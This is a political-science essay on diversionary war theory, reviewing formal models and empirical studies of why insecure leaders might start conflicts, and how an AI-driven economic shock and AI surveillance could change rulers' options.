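For a leader's political gain to cause war, it has to come from fighting and be unavailable in peace. If the public would reward the leader equally for territory won by negotiation, B could offer the territory and remove the reason for war. If the leader gains only from a military victory, and the chance of victory is even, the reward for winning would have to exceed 0.20 to eliminate the bargaining range. Leaders can also suffer personally from war, which widens that range. How often the gains are large enough is an empirical question, and Arena and Bak (2015), in *Diversionary Incentives, Rally Effects,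 and Crisis Bargaining*, saw no strong evidence yet that vulnerable leaders enter conflicts in the hope of becoming more popular.

### When defeat can add little punishment

In Goemans and Fey's model, a leader who is removed gets nothing, however badly the war went. They suggest relaxing this assumption, since total defeat may bring a far worse fate than a moderate loss, and the difference may depend on the type of regime. In Chiozza and Goemans's (2011) theory, which centres on the leader's fate, leaders who expect regular removal have much to lose from a conflict and little to gain. The reverse is true of leaders who expect forcible removal, because their punishment is truncated, meaning that they already expect the worst personal fate and defeat abroad can add little to it.

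In a hypothetical example, a prime minister and a dictator each have a 20 per cent chance of keeping office in peace and a 30 per cent chance of keeping it by going to war and winning. Keeping office is worth 10 to both. The prime minister expects a quiet retirement worth 6 after losing office in peace, but disgrace worth 0 after losing a war. The dictator expects prison or execution, worth 0, in both cases.

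| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 |
| Dictator | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 |

The dictator prefers war and the prime minister prefers peace, although they have the same chance of winning. Even a 60 per cent chance of victory wouldn't persuade the prime minister, because war would then be worth only 6.

The danger of removal also has to be high, because a brutal political system doesn't by itself give a secure ruler a reason to gamble on war. A dictator who would be executed if overthrown, but who has a 90 per cent chance of surviving in peace, would have an expected payoff of 9 from peace and only 3 from war.

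Rulers also usually have more to lose from a defeat in war than from a coup. They may have children, an ethnic group or a political movement that would suffer more after a defeat. They may also hope to survive a coup by escaping. If the dictator in the example has a one in four chance of escaping a coup into an exile worth 6, the value of peace rises to 3.2. Peace is then the better choice, provided that losing a war would rule out escape.

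### Fighting for survival

Chiozza and Goemans distinguish leaders who gamble for resurrection, and so need the conflict to succeed, from leaders who fight for survival and need only the conflict itself. A leader fighting for survival can send disloyal troops to the front and use the war as a reason to arrest critics as traitors or put loyal officers in charge of the capital.

Liporace's model shows how this could work on a whole population. People who rebel during a war weaken their own country's army, so a rebellion may let the enemy win. The more people fear the enemy, the more bad government they will tolerate. The model leaves out victory and counts only the net cost of being at war.

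To take invented figures, suppose a country produces 100 and its people would rebel against a tax rate above 30 per cent. War reduces production to 90, but fear of the enemy raises the highest tolerable rate to 45 per cent. The ruler collects

0.30 × 100 = 30 in peace and 0.45 × 90 = 40.5 in war

and is better off, while the people's income after tax falls from 70 to 49.5. A ruler whose revenue had collapsed as AI took over paid work might find this attractive, provided the war didn't destroy too much of what was left to tax.

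In Liporace's model, citizens can publicly support their ruler during tension abroad, which makes it harder for them to rebel later. The ruler can then raise taxes without fighting, so citizens may rationally rally behind a leader they dislike to avoid war. In some cases, the ruler starts the tension only to get this support, and would have stayed at peace if citizens couldn't give it.

Voters may also avoid changing leaders in the middle of a war. *The Political Economy of Warfare* (Glaeser, 2006) assumes that citizens know how good the incumbent is at running a war but not how good the challenger would be. An incumbent with above-average military skill can then start a war to make that skill matter at the next election, although leading a country at war is less pleasant.

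Suppose office is worth 1 in peace and 0.8 in war, and that a war would raise the leader's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. For a leader with a 40 per cent chance of surviving in peace, war is worth

0.8 × (0.40 + 0.15) = 0.44

which is better than 0.40. For a leader with an 80 per cent chance, war is worth 0.76, which is worse than 0.80. The temptation disappears at 60 per cent. Popular leaders are therefore less likely to start a war in Glaeser's model, and leaders who value office highly are more likely to.

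These motives lead to different kinds of conflict. A leader who gambles needs an operation that could bring a large success, even if it could also end in disaster. A ruler who fights for survival may prefer a long, limited, low-risk confrontation with a frightening enemy. Such a ruler has reason to avoid a war that arms many discontented citizens, or one that sends loyal regiments away while plotters remain in the capital.

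### Why the ruler can't simply buy off the opposition

A ruler who fears a coup could offer the plotters more money or power instead of going to war. Because war is expensive, both sides should be able to find a deal they prefer to it. Chiozza and Goemans attribute the failure to reach such a deal to a commitment problem between ruler and opposition, which can arise when a shock temporarily weakens the ruler.

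Suppose that a ruler and a group of generals divide 100 a year for five years. The treasury is short of money this year, so a coup would succeed with probability 0.6. From next year the ruler will have recovered, and a coup would succeed with probability only 0.1. A successful coup gives the generals everything from then on. Leaving aside what a failed coup would cost them, a coup this year is worth

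0.6 × 500 = 300

to the generals. If they wait, the ruler can hand over at most 100 this year. Over the following four years they can expect only about 0.1 × 400 = 40, because that is all they could then get by threatening a coup. Waiting is worth 140, so the generals act now.

The ruler would promise the generals 65 a year for all five years, a total of 325. They would accept if they believed the promise, but they know the ruler will have no reason to keep it once the treasury is full again. Powell (2006) traces commitment problems between states to large and rapid shifts in power, and the ruler's expected recovery is such a shift inside one country.

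A permanently weak ruler could make a more believable promise than a temporarily weak one. If a coup had a 0.6 probability of success every year, the generals could punish a broken promise at any time, so the ruler would have to keep paying them. A brief weakness that both sides expect to pass is dangerous because it gives the opposition a reason to strike before it ends.

The generals' promises have the same problem. They may offer the ruler a safe retirement in return for a quiet resignation, but a ruler who has given up the army and the police cannot force them to keep their word. They may also see a former ruler with loyal followers as a threat worth removing.

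A ruler can use war to survive without relying on anyone's promise. If sending the generals' units to the border cuts this year's chance of a successful coup from 0.6 to 0.2, the coup is worth only 100 to them, and the ruler can afford to pay them to wait. A short conflict would be enough if it lasted until the treasury recovered. However, the generals might realize what the ruler was doing and launch the coup as soon as they received the order to move.

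### How well the assumptions hold

In Goemans and Fey's model, leaders can choose any gamble with a given average outcome. Real leaders have only a few military plans to choose from, and many carry too little or too much risk. A border raid may be too small to impress anyone, while an invasion may be more than the army can manage. Leaders do have some control over the risk. Goemans and Fey give the example of moving troops from one part of a front to mass them for a breakthrough elsewhere, which also makes an enemy breakthrough more likely.

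A leader can benefit from a gamble without fine control over the risk. Under the model's formula, a leader heading for 0.4 who can manage only an even gamble between 0.3 and 0.5 still raises the chance of survival from 8 to about 25 per cent. The enemy's choices are a bigger practical difficulty. In the model, the other side can add to the risk but can't reduce it. A real enemy might refuse battle and give up a worthless hill, denying the leader the famous victory the plan required.

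The assumption that leaders care only about office is more important. Goemans and Fey say that relaxing it barely changes their results, which is true for moderate gambles. The 50-50 gamble between 0.2 and 0.6 leaves the country's average outcome unchanged, so a leader who also values the country's share has no reason to refuse it.

A leader who cares even slightly about the country's outcome may refuse a long shot. The one in ten gamble described earlier raised the leader's chance of survival by just over one percentage point but cut the country's average outcome by 0.34. A leader who valued the whole prize at even 5 per cent of the value of office would turn it down. Ordinary patriotism or concern for a place in history should therefore prevent many of the worst gambles, though some temptation would remain.

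The models also assume that leaders know the odds. Glaeser mentions overconfidence as another explanation for popular but disastrous wars, since years of propaganda about the nation's strength may convince people that they will win. A ruler who believes the propaganda may start a war without seeing it as a gamble. Historians could easily mistake such a war for a desperate gamble, because in both cases an unpopular government attacks with poor prospects.

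Leaders can also misjudge their position at home. Suppose a ruler is heading for 0.6 but hears rumours of a plot and becomes convinced the figure is 0.4. The ruler then chooses a gamble that spreads the result by 0.2 in each direction, which cuts the chance of survival from 92 per cent to 54 per cent. The opposite mistake leads to peace, since a ruler who wrongly feels safe sees no reason to take a risk.

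The shape of the curve depends on how many people decide the leader's fate. Goemans and Fey suspect that leaders with larger selectorates have more extreme attitudes to risk, but they leave the question for later research. An exact calculation supports their suspicion. If nine officers decide independently and each has a 0.4 chance of backing the ruler, he has a 27 per cent chance of survival. A gamble that is equally likely to change each officer's chance of backing him to 0.2 or 0.6 raises his chance of survival to only 38 per cent. With 200 members, the same gamble raises it from almost nothing to about 50 per cent.

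Officers in a small junta watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and a few defections can lead to a general rush to the winning side. Even so, the curve alone gives a dictator who answers to nine officers less reason to gamble than a leader who answers to a large electorate. The argument that dictators are more dangerous therefore has to rest mainly on what happens to them after they fall, or on their ability to use a war against their rivals.

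## Whether leaders at risk of removal start more conflicts

If truncated punishment makes war attractive, leaders who fear a coup should start more conflicts than secure leaders, and leaders who fear losing an election should not. Researchers looked for a link between insecurity and conflict for decades, mostly by comparing countries instead of individual leaders, and their results disagreed. *Leaders and International Conflict*, a 2011 book by Chiozza and Goemans, contains the main test that treats coups and elections separately. The results support the distinction, but the effect is small among autocrats, where the theory implies it should be large.

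### When all removals count the same

Chiozza and Goemans had earlier reached a very different result in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), which analysed 1,364 leaders who held office between 1919 and 1992. Their data contain one entry per leader per year, so the United States has two entries for 1953, one for Truman and one for Eisenhower. Each entry records whether the leader lost office that year and whether they started an international crisis by threatening or using force.

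The risk of removal may lead a leader to start a crisis, but a crisis may also raise that risk, so simply comparing the two columns would be misleading. To separate the two effects, Chiozza and Goemans first used background facts, such as regime type and the state of the economy, to predict each leader's risk of removal and risk of starting a crisis. They then used these predictions instead of actual events, with the predicted risk of removal explaining crises and the predicted risk of a crisis explaining removals.

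This method works only if one factor affects removal without directly affecting conflict, and another affects conflict without directly affecting removal. For the first, *Avoiding Diversionary Targets* (Chiozza and Goemans 2004), a study of which leaders other states challenge, relies partly on age. Older leaders lose office more often, and Chiozza and Goemans knew of no theory that gives foreign states a reason to target a leader for being old. If an assumption like this is wrong, the method can attribute an effect to the wrong cause.

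The 2003 results contradicted the diversionary idea in two ways. Leaders at higher risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis, and a higher risk of crisis made leaders more likely to lose office. One explanation, which Chiozza and Goemans took from earlier work by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson, is that leaders prefer to fight when they have enough support to stay in office after a defeat.

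### Coups and elections counted separately

The 2011 book covers 342 crises that leaders triggered between 1919 and 2003. It again allows for causation in both directions, but estimates the risks of regular and forcible removal separately. In these estimates, the two risks have opposite effects.

| Leader | Change in the risk of removal | Chance of starting a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Average leader of a mixed regime (part democratic, part autocratic) | Forcible removal rises from 1 in 10 to 3 in 10 | Rises from 8.1% to 13.6% |
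| Leader of a parliamentary democracy | Regular removal rises from 1 in 10 to 3 in 10 | Falls from 1.1% to almost zero |
| Autocrat | Forcible removal rises across the range usually observed | Rises from 6.88% to 9.11% |

Opposite effects can cancel out in a study that pools all removals. In the table, the extra danger adds 5.5 percentage points to the mixed-regime leader's chance of starting a crisis and subtracts about 1.1 points from the parliamentary leader's. A sample with five such parliamentary leaders for every mixed-regime leader would show no average effect, and one with a higher share of parliamentary leaders would show that insecurity makes leaders less likely to start a crisis. This may explain the 2003 article's finding and why so many earlier studies disagreed.

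The effects are real but limited. Even when the risk of a coup or revolt triples, a mixed-regime leader has an 86 per cent chance of starting no crisis. For autocrats, moving from the low to the high end of the usual range of risk raises the chance of starting a crisis by 2.2 percentage points, or about one extra crisis for every 45 leaders. Only a severe AI economic shock would triple a ruler's risk of forcible removal, and on these figures most of the rulers it threatened would still not start a conflict.

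Whether a leader is a hawk or a dove also matters. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ*, on the Journal of Politics Blog, describes a similar two-way analysis of the years 1919 to 2001. Hawks were more likely than doves to start a crisis, but the gap narrowed as removal became more likely. A leader's outlook may therefore be a better guide to behaviour when the leader is secure in office.

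### Whether conflict helps a leader survive

A gamble for resurrection makes sense only if winning helps the leader stay in office. In the 2004 data, victory lowered a leader's risk of losing office and defeat raised it, as the theory requires, but a draw lowered the risk about as much as a victory did. A leader who can survive with a draw does not need to gamble on an unlikely victory. The finding fits better with fighting for survival, which can work without a victory. It is also uncertain, because none of the three outcomes had a statistically clear effect once Chiozza and Goemans allowed for the risk of becoming a target.

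Victory in war looks more valuable to leaders in some earlier work. Chiozza and Goemans describe a study by Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson of 191 cases in which states took part in wars between 1823 and 1974. It found that victory lengthened leaders' time in office and heavy battle deaths shortened it. But these leaders had mostly chosen their wars, presumably including many they expected to win, so the results are a poor guide to what a desperate leader could gain from a war they were unlikely to win.

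A later study of 588 leaders by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that fighting a war went with a much lower risk of removal for democratic leaders. For non-democratic leaders, the estimate pointed towards a higher risk but was too uncertain to rule out no effect. If war does endanger dictators, it could be worth trying only for those already in serious trouble. The 2003 finding that a looming crisis makes removal more likely has the same implication, because the added risk should deter moderately insecure leaders more than a ruler who expects to fall within weeks.

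### Recessions and re-election

In their 2003 analysis, Chiozza and Goemans found that growth made leaders safer, and that safer leaders started more crises. But among leaders with the same risk of removal, those with growing economies started fewer crises. A slump would therefore make leaders too insecure to risk a conflict while also giving them a separate reason to start one. Chiozza and Goemans grouped all kinds of removal together, so insecurity might well have the opposite effect in a country where a slump leads to coups rather than lost elections.

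The best-known evidence that recessions lead to conflict is *War Politics* (Hess and Orphanides, 1995), which found that the United States started conflicts significantly more often after a recession had begun in a president's first term than at other times. Its theory resembles Glaeser's, except that voters learn how well a president runs a war only once a war begins, which gives a president with a poor economic record a reason to start one.

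*The Dangerous Temptation to Use War as an Electoral Strategy* (Bini Smaghi, 2026) estimates that the chance of the United States starting a conflict exceeds 60 per cent in the year before a re-election bid, particularly when the economy is weak. A figure that high must include conflicts smaller than major wars. Bini Smaghi adds three later examples from the years before presidential elections: Kuwait in 1991, Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011. These examples are weak support because they were picked for having a conflict and leave out the pre-election years that had none.

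Zeigler et al. (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, tested the idea on 48 democracies with term limits. Recessions made leaders more likely to start conflicts, but only when the leaders could still run again, as one would expect if they were using conflict to win votes. Yet leaders in their final term, who could not seek re-election, were more likely to start conflicts overall, perhaps because they were freer to act or concerned about their legacy.

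These results are hard to reconcile with the 2011 book's finding that parliamentary leaders became more peaceful as regular removal became more likely. One possible reason is that presidents usually serve fixed terms, which gives them time to benefit from a war before voters decide, while a party can drop a prime minister before the next election. A recession is also only a rough sign that a president is at risk of losing office, since some win re-election despite one.

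Even the American evidence is disputed. *Domestic Turmoil and Diversionary Hypothesis* (Zhang, 2024) reviews studies that found more use of force during downturns, but also work by James Meernik and Peter Waterman that found almost no link between presidents' domestic troubles and their use of force. Zhang considers the evidence stronger for major powers than for states in general, citing research that found major powers used force more often as inflation and unemployment rose. Major powers can reach distant targets, so they have more opportunities to use force when their leaders are in trouble at home.

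### A shrinking prize in the laboratory

An experiment can show how the same two rivals would have behaved with a better economy, which history can't. For *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) recruited 296 students at Shandong University in China and paired them for a 21-round game. In each round the players could share a sum of money equally, or either could challenge the other. A challenge destroyed a tenth of the money, cost the challenger a further 1 per cent, and divided what remained according to strength. One player's share of the strength fell gradually from 0.8 to 0.2, while the other's rose from 0.2 to 0.8.

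The prize shrank from 30,000 tokens a round to 10,000 for some pairs, grew from 10,000 to 30,000 for others, and stayed at 20,000 for the rest. The total over the game was the same for every pair. Purely selfish players should fight in 76.2 per cent of rounds in all three versions, because every payoff rises or falls in proportion to the prize.

| Prize over time | Rounds with conflict |
|---|---|
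| Shrinking | 73.7% |
| Constant | 67.8% |
| Growing | 58.4% |

The difference between shrinking and growing prizes is unlikely to be due to chance, and it appeared in the first round, when 83.3 per cent of the stronger players challenged if the prize was about to shrink, compared with 56.0 per cent if it was about to grow. Early choices also tended to last. Pairs that fought in the first round fought in 78.0 per cent of later rounds, compared with 37.7 per cent for pairs that began peacefully.

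Part of the difference may come from how much money is at stake early on. With 30,000 tokens, the stronger player gets 15,000 from sharing and 21,300 from a challenge, a gain of 6,300. With 10,000 tokens, the gain is only 2,100. A player who holds back early in the growing version gives up little and may earn goodwill that is worth more later, when the prize is large and the other player is strong. Jiang and colleagues give roughly this explanation and add that players may find attacking unpleasant.

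They also compared players with similar strength and similar sums at stake but different prospects. Players who were strong early in the growing version challenged 55.0 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent for players who were strong late in the shrinking version. However, the late players had less to protect in the rest of the game, and many had already been challenged and might have wanted to retaliate.

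No player in the game could lose office. The game is closer to a preventive war between a declining state and a rising one than to a ruler's gamble to stay in power, and it suggests that bad economic prospects can make conflict more likely even when no leader is at risk of removal. In a separate survey of 813 Americans, respondents thought conflict between the United States and China more likely in a scenario of slow global growth. The survey measured what people expect, which may have little to do with what governments would do.

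### How much unrest, and whose

Unrest is a more direct sign of political danger than a recession. Zhang argues that leaders are most likely to start conflicts when unrest is moderate, because they are worried enough to want a foreign success and still strong enough to attempt one. Leaders can handle a few protests with repression or concessions, while those facing a revolution need their soldiers at home and can't expect the public to rally behind them.

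Zhang tested this on disputes over land, sea and rivers between 1962 and 2001, mainly in the Americas and Western Europe. The test counted eight kinds of event, from demonstrations to guerrilla war, and measured whether more of them in one year led a state to threaten or use force over the disputed issue in the next. Zhang found no effect when fitting a straight line to the data, but did find one when fitting a curve. The chance that a state would threaten or use force rose by about half as the count went from 0 to 30, peaked near 40 and then fell.

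The evidence for the curve is thin. It only just passes a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and would fail the stricter two-tailed test that most researchers use. Zhang reports that the chance of a dispute drops by 80 per cent between 30 and 80 events, but the published coefficients imply a drop of about a third, or at most about half after allowing for rounding. The event count also isn't adjusted for country size. Large countries have more riots, so the pattern at high counts may partly reflect size rather than a government's desperation. The pattern is statistically much clearer in the most important disputes, such as those over historic homelands or valuable resources, but these make up only 622 of the 5,766 observations.

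Zhang also compared kinds of unrest. Trouble within the elite, measured by purges and government crises, was associated with more disputes, and the chance of starting one rose by 40 per cent as the number of such events went from none to seven. Strikes, riots and demonstrations had no clear effect. This fits the idea that leaders worry most about the people who can remove them, but the finding on elite trouble is equally marginal. Purges are also carried out by rulers against their opponents, so they may reflect a ruler's strength as much as weakness.

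The most violent category, which included attempted coups, terrorism, assassinations and guerrilla war, had no clear effect either. This differs from the 2011 book, where the danger of forcible removal made crises more likely, but the book estimates the risk of removal, while Zhang counts violence that has already happened. A ruler may have time to send suspect generals to the border before a revolt starts, but probably not once the capital is full of rebels.

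### Whether the public wants a fight, or rewards one

People who are angry about the economy might demand a tougher foreign policy, which a leader could simply follow. *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?* (Alkon and Logan, 2025) tested this in China with a survey experiment on two possible sources of discontent, the coronavirus and an economic slowdown. The experiment had strong direct effects, but Alkon and Logan found no sign, across hundreds of analyses and subgroups, that conditions at home changed the foreign policy people wanted.

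That is good evidence, at least in China, against the idea that hardship leads to war by making the public demand it. But the public may still reward victory in a war it didn't demand, and a leader who uses a conflict to get rid of rivals doesn't need public demand.

Public support for a leader sometimes jumps in a crisis. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) lists the best-known American examples of this rally effect: 26 points for Jimmy Carter after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, 30 for George H. W. Bush after the quick victory over Iraq in 1991, and 39 for George W. Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the first and last cases, foreigners had attacked Americans, so those cases are a poor guide to what a president would gain by starting a war.

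Rallies of this size are rare. Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, found only three conflicts from the Second World War onwards that clearly raised a president's net approval by ten points or more: the Gulf War (29), the Second World War (19) and the Iraq War (17). Net approval is the share of people who approve minus the share who disapprove. If 10 people in 100 switch from disapproving to approving, approval rises by 10 points and net approval by 20, so these rallies were smaller than they look beside the approval figures for Carter and the Bushes.

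The Gulf War shows how fast a rally can build. George H. W. Bush's approval rose from 64 per cent just before the American strikes began to 82 per cent within about a week, and reached 89 per cent after the ceasefire, according to RealClearPolling's *How Trump's Approval Stacks Up Against Modern Wartime Presidents* (2026). He lost the presidential election twenty months later. A rally helps an elected leader only if it comes shortly before voters go to the polls.

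The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 produced no rally for Donald Trump. His average approval fell from 41 per cent at the start of the war to 39 per cent by 7 April. One of the first polls found the public evenly split on the war, and the other early polls all found more opponents than supporters. By 20 April, support for the war had dropped to 31 per cent in a YouGov poll. Rising petrol prices were only part of the reason. A week into the war, 59 per cent of voters said that Iran had not posed an imminent military threat, and the same share said the president should have gone to Congress first. Ramsay and Gallagher caution that tariffs and harsh immigration enforcement were also hurting Trump's ratings, so nobody can isolate the war's effect on them.

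A ruler who fears a coup has to impress military officers, and approval ratings may be a poor measure of their views. Chiozza and Goemans studied actual losses of office across all kinds of regime and found no sign that the threat of being attacked made leaders safer. They admit that their yearly data could miss a rally in support that lasts only weeks. Such a short rally might be enough to break up a plot, but it would do little for a government that had permanently lost its tax base.

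### Why finding no effect proves less than it seems to

Other governments can see when a leader is at risk of losing office. A leader who would benefit at home from a fight can credibly hold out for more in any dispute, and is therefore an unattractive opponent. In the 2004 study, leaders at higher risk of losing office were less likely to become targets in an international crisis. The pattern was clearest in democracies and weaker in mixed regimes. The estimate for autocrats was in the same direction but too uncertain to count as evidence.

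Such caution could hide a real temptation. Suppose 20 of 100 insecure leaders want a conflict, compared with 5 of 100 secure leaders. If rivals avoid or appease 15 of the 20, each group starts 5 conflicts. A researcher who counts conflicts would conclude that insecurity makes no difference, although it quadrupled the number of leaders who wanted to fight.

Without limits, this argument would make the theory impossible to disprove, because more conflicts would support it and fewer would be explained by rivals being careful. The evidence on targets is also only indirectly relevant, because leaders can still provoke rivals who have stopped provoking them. To show that avoidance explains the missing conflicts, researchers would need to find that rivals made concessions to leaders in trouble but not to leaders who were safe.

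Many insecure leaders also lack a convenient opponent. Zhang cites research by Sara Mitchell and Brandon Prins in which turmoil at home led to more disputes between established rivals but fewer between other states. An average over all countries combines these opposite effects. Whether a government in economic trouble starts a conflict may depend as much on whether it has an old quarrel with a neighbour as on how deep the slump is.

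Crises are also rare, so studies could easily fail to detect an effect large enough to worry about, especially if they cover a single country or region. The 342 crises in the 2011 book come to about four a year worldwide. Suppose the danger of a coup doubles a leader's yearly chance of starting a crisis, from 3 to 6 per cent. Among 100 leaders in that danger, we would expect 6 crises in a year instead of 3, but there would be 6 or more about 8 per cent of the time even if the danger had no effect.

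The biggest difficulty is that starting a crisis is usually far from risking everything. Zhang's data include threats and displays of force, so a government that sends a patrol boat into disputed waters counts the same as one that shells a border post. Chiozza and Goemans also count threats alongside the use of force. A link between insecurity and crises might therefore come mostly from low-risk posturing. Researchers could also miss a real effect, because a few insecure rulers could stake everything on a war without changing the average number of crises.

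The size of conflicts gets much less attention than their number. In *Economic Conditions, Elections, and the Magnitude of Foreign Conflicts*, Hess and Orphanides (2001) extended their theory to leaders who want re-election but also care somewhat about the public's welfare. In the extended theory, such leaders still start more conflicts after recessions but may keep them small, and American data from the Cold War fit that prediction. A ruler who expects prison or execution, and not just the loss of office that American presidents face, has less reason to settle for a small conflict if only a large success would keep the army loyal.

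## What threatened leaders do instead of fighting

A ruler who fears a coup can arrest the plotters, pay the soldiers, blame somebody else, settle quarrels with the neighbours or leave the country. War is tempting only when it serves the ruler better than any of these. In the earlier example, war raised a dictator's chance of keeping office from 20 to 30 per cent. If arresting the plotters would raise it to 50 per cent, the dictator has no reason to fight. If the police then stop obeying because nobody has paid them, war becomes the better choice, although its odds have not changed. An AI economic shock can therefore make war more likely just by removing alternatives, but AI can also make war less likely if it makes one of them easier.

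### Giving up land for quiet borders

Some governments in trouble at home have made peace with their neighbours. Fravel (2005), in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, studied the 23 territorial disputes China has had since the Communists took power in 1949. China offered substantial compromises in 17 of them and usually received less than half of the disputed land. It compromised in all 16 disputes along its land frontiers and in one of four over offshore islands, but never over Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macao, which its leaders regard as part of the homeland.

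Most of the offers came when the government was in danger at home.

| Danger at home | Neighbours offered a compromise | What China received or offered to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt in Tibet, 1959 | Burma, Nepal, India | 18% of the land disputed with Burma and 6% with Nepal; offered to keep 26% with India, which refused |
| Famine, and unrest in Xinjiang, 1962 | North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Soviet Union | 29% with Mongolia, 60% with Pakistan, nothing with Afghanistan |
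| Tiananmen protests, 1989 | Soviet Union, Laos, Vietnam | About half in each case |
| Separatist violence in Xinjiang, 1990s | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | 22% with Kazakhstan, 32% with Kyrgyzstan, 4% of the Pamir mountains disputed with Tajikistan |

Fravel explains that governments usually leave a border dispute alone because using force risks defeat and giving up land angers people at home, while repeating an old claim has few drawbacks. But a dispute also strains relations with the neighbour, which does more harm if rebels can hide across the border or the government badly needs trade.

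Suppose a claim is worth 4 to a ruler, and settling for half, worth 2, would bring good relations with the neighbour. In a quiet year, bad relations cost 1, so keeping the whole claim is worth 3 and the ruler won't settle. If a revolt raises that cost to 6, keeping the whole claim is worth −2, and the ruler does better to settle.

China got practical help in return. Nepal let Chinese troops pursue Tibetan rebels on its territory, and in the 1990s Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China and closed newspapers. Chinese documents support Fravel's account of the motive. Army regulations from May 1960 stated that stabilising the south-west required calm on both sides of the border. Fravel argues against the rival explanation that China was seeking support against the Soviet Union, because the first offers came while relations with Moscow were still cordial and China later negotiated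 with the Soviet Union too.

The offers came in clusters, so they are weaker evidence than 17 separate decisions would be. Fravel also admits that three compromises don't fit the explanation, including one in 1957, when China transferred an island to North Vietnam to help it against the United States. China also made no offers during the early Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1969, despite the chaos in the country. Fravel responds that China's leaders had created that chaos on purpose and that the foreign ministry had stopped working.

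China's 1962 war with India is harder to interpret, because China was making concessions to other neighbours at the time. According to Fravel, China attacked to force India to negotiate after India refused to hold unconditional talks. A government that needs a quiet border may therefore fight for one if the neighbour refuses a deal.

Neighbours can do much more about rebels than about a plot in the capital. In all four periods, the danger came from rebels or angry citizens rather than from generals planning a coup. A ruler who fears the army may make things worse by giving away land that soldiers have fought for. The Chinese army reportedly pulled its members out of a joint working group to protest concessions to Vietnam.

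After an AI economic shock, a government that had lost its export work might still gain a lot from a border settlement, because it could trade more and spend less on defence. It would find it easier to settle a dispute over empty mountains than one over a province full of its own ethnic group.

### States that can neither pay nor repress

Oakes (2012), in *Diversionary War*, treats foreign conflict as one of several ways to deal with unrest. Her earlier article, *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands*, describes a government's options as reforming, repressing its opponents or starting a conflict abroad. A government may choose conflict mainly because it can't reform or repress, rather than because it expects a great rally of public support. One of her cases is Argentina's 1982 invasion, which Fravel (2010) also examined in *The Limits of Diversion*.

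Whether leaders can avoid fighting depends largely on what Oakes calls extractive capacity, the money and other resources a state can raise from its society. A state that collects little tax may be unable to afford enough food subsidies and public jobs to placate people, or enough police and prisons to repress them. If most governments can do one or the other, only a minority will respond to unrest by turning to conflict abroad, which could be one reason studies of unrest and conflict find such weak average effects.

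An AI economic shock would push some governments towards that minority by cutting revenue from wage taxes, though a government can lose revenue and still have the capacity to raise more. A state with honest tax offices and good records could start taxing company profits, land or electricity within a year or two, but one that has always relied on a few large employers to hand over their workers' taxes might have no other way to collect money.

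War costs money too, but a bankrupt government may still choose it because it has already paid for its ships, aircraft and ammunition. A short attack using existing stocks could need less new cash than a year of subsidies for a whole population. Oakes concludes that diversion is at best an ineffectual way to manage unrest, which should deter a leader who has a better option.

Soldiers are usually the cheapest group for an insecure ruler to pay, because they are fewer than pensioners or the unemployed. Jonathan Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, used worldwide data from 1962 to 2000 to test whether such payments replace conflict. In dictatorships, the incentive to divert attention abroad faded as military funding grew, but democracies still tended to use diversion. Powell argues that dictators pass much of the money to the armed forces as private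 benefits, largely allowances, while democracies have to spend it more openly on defence, which strengthens their military.

The finding suggests that late pay for soldiers is one of the more worrying effects an AI economic shock could have on a dictatorship. The danger may be greater than Powell's pattern suggests, because soldiers who lose an allowance they are used to may be angrier than soldiers who never had one.

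A ruler who can't pay the opposition now can promise to pay later, but the opposition may doubt the promise for the same reason as the generals in the earlier example.

A threatened leader can blame someone at home, which costs less than paying people for their support. A president can quickly sack the finance minister. After mass lay-offs, AI companies would be an obvious target, though a government that depended on their taxes would have to be careful. A leader may also turn on a minority, sometimes with soldiers. Oakes's cases include James Buchanan's decision to send troops to Mormon Utah in 1857, a diversion inside the United States. Blame may satisfy voters for a while, but the government still has to pay the army, and generals who can see the accounts are unlikely to believe the accusations.

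### AI makes it cheaper to watch people

Repression used to need large numbers of police and informers. AI can do some of their work, and the best evidence on whether it helps a government stay in control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched police purchases of facial recognition with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott.

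Unrest led police to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, the number of facial-recognition contracts rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

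It is harder to find out whether the technology reduces unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences in local weather. When unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, a city's weather affects whether it breaks out there too, since a thunderstorm, for example, can keep people at home. They tested whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police already had more AI.

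An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the number of extra incidents during favourable weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by about half. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect some cities being better run.

Beraja and colleagues' numbers measure how strongly a city reacts to a trigger, not a fall in total protest. The estimate for AI alone is also uncertain. It is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in two of its four versions, while the estimate for AI combined with cameras is significant in every version.

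Newer research suggests that AI also helps a government control its own staff. Chinese cities employ grid workers to watch households and settle local disputes. Many of these workers must now carry phones that track their movements, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that monitored their grid workers this way had fewer protests, according to Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center (2026). Such monitoring might be valuable after an economic shock, when badly paid local officials would be tempted to stop doing their jobs.

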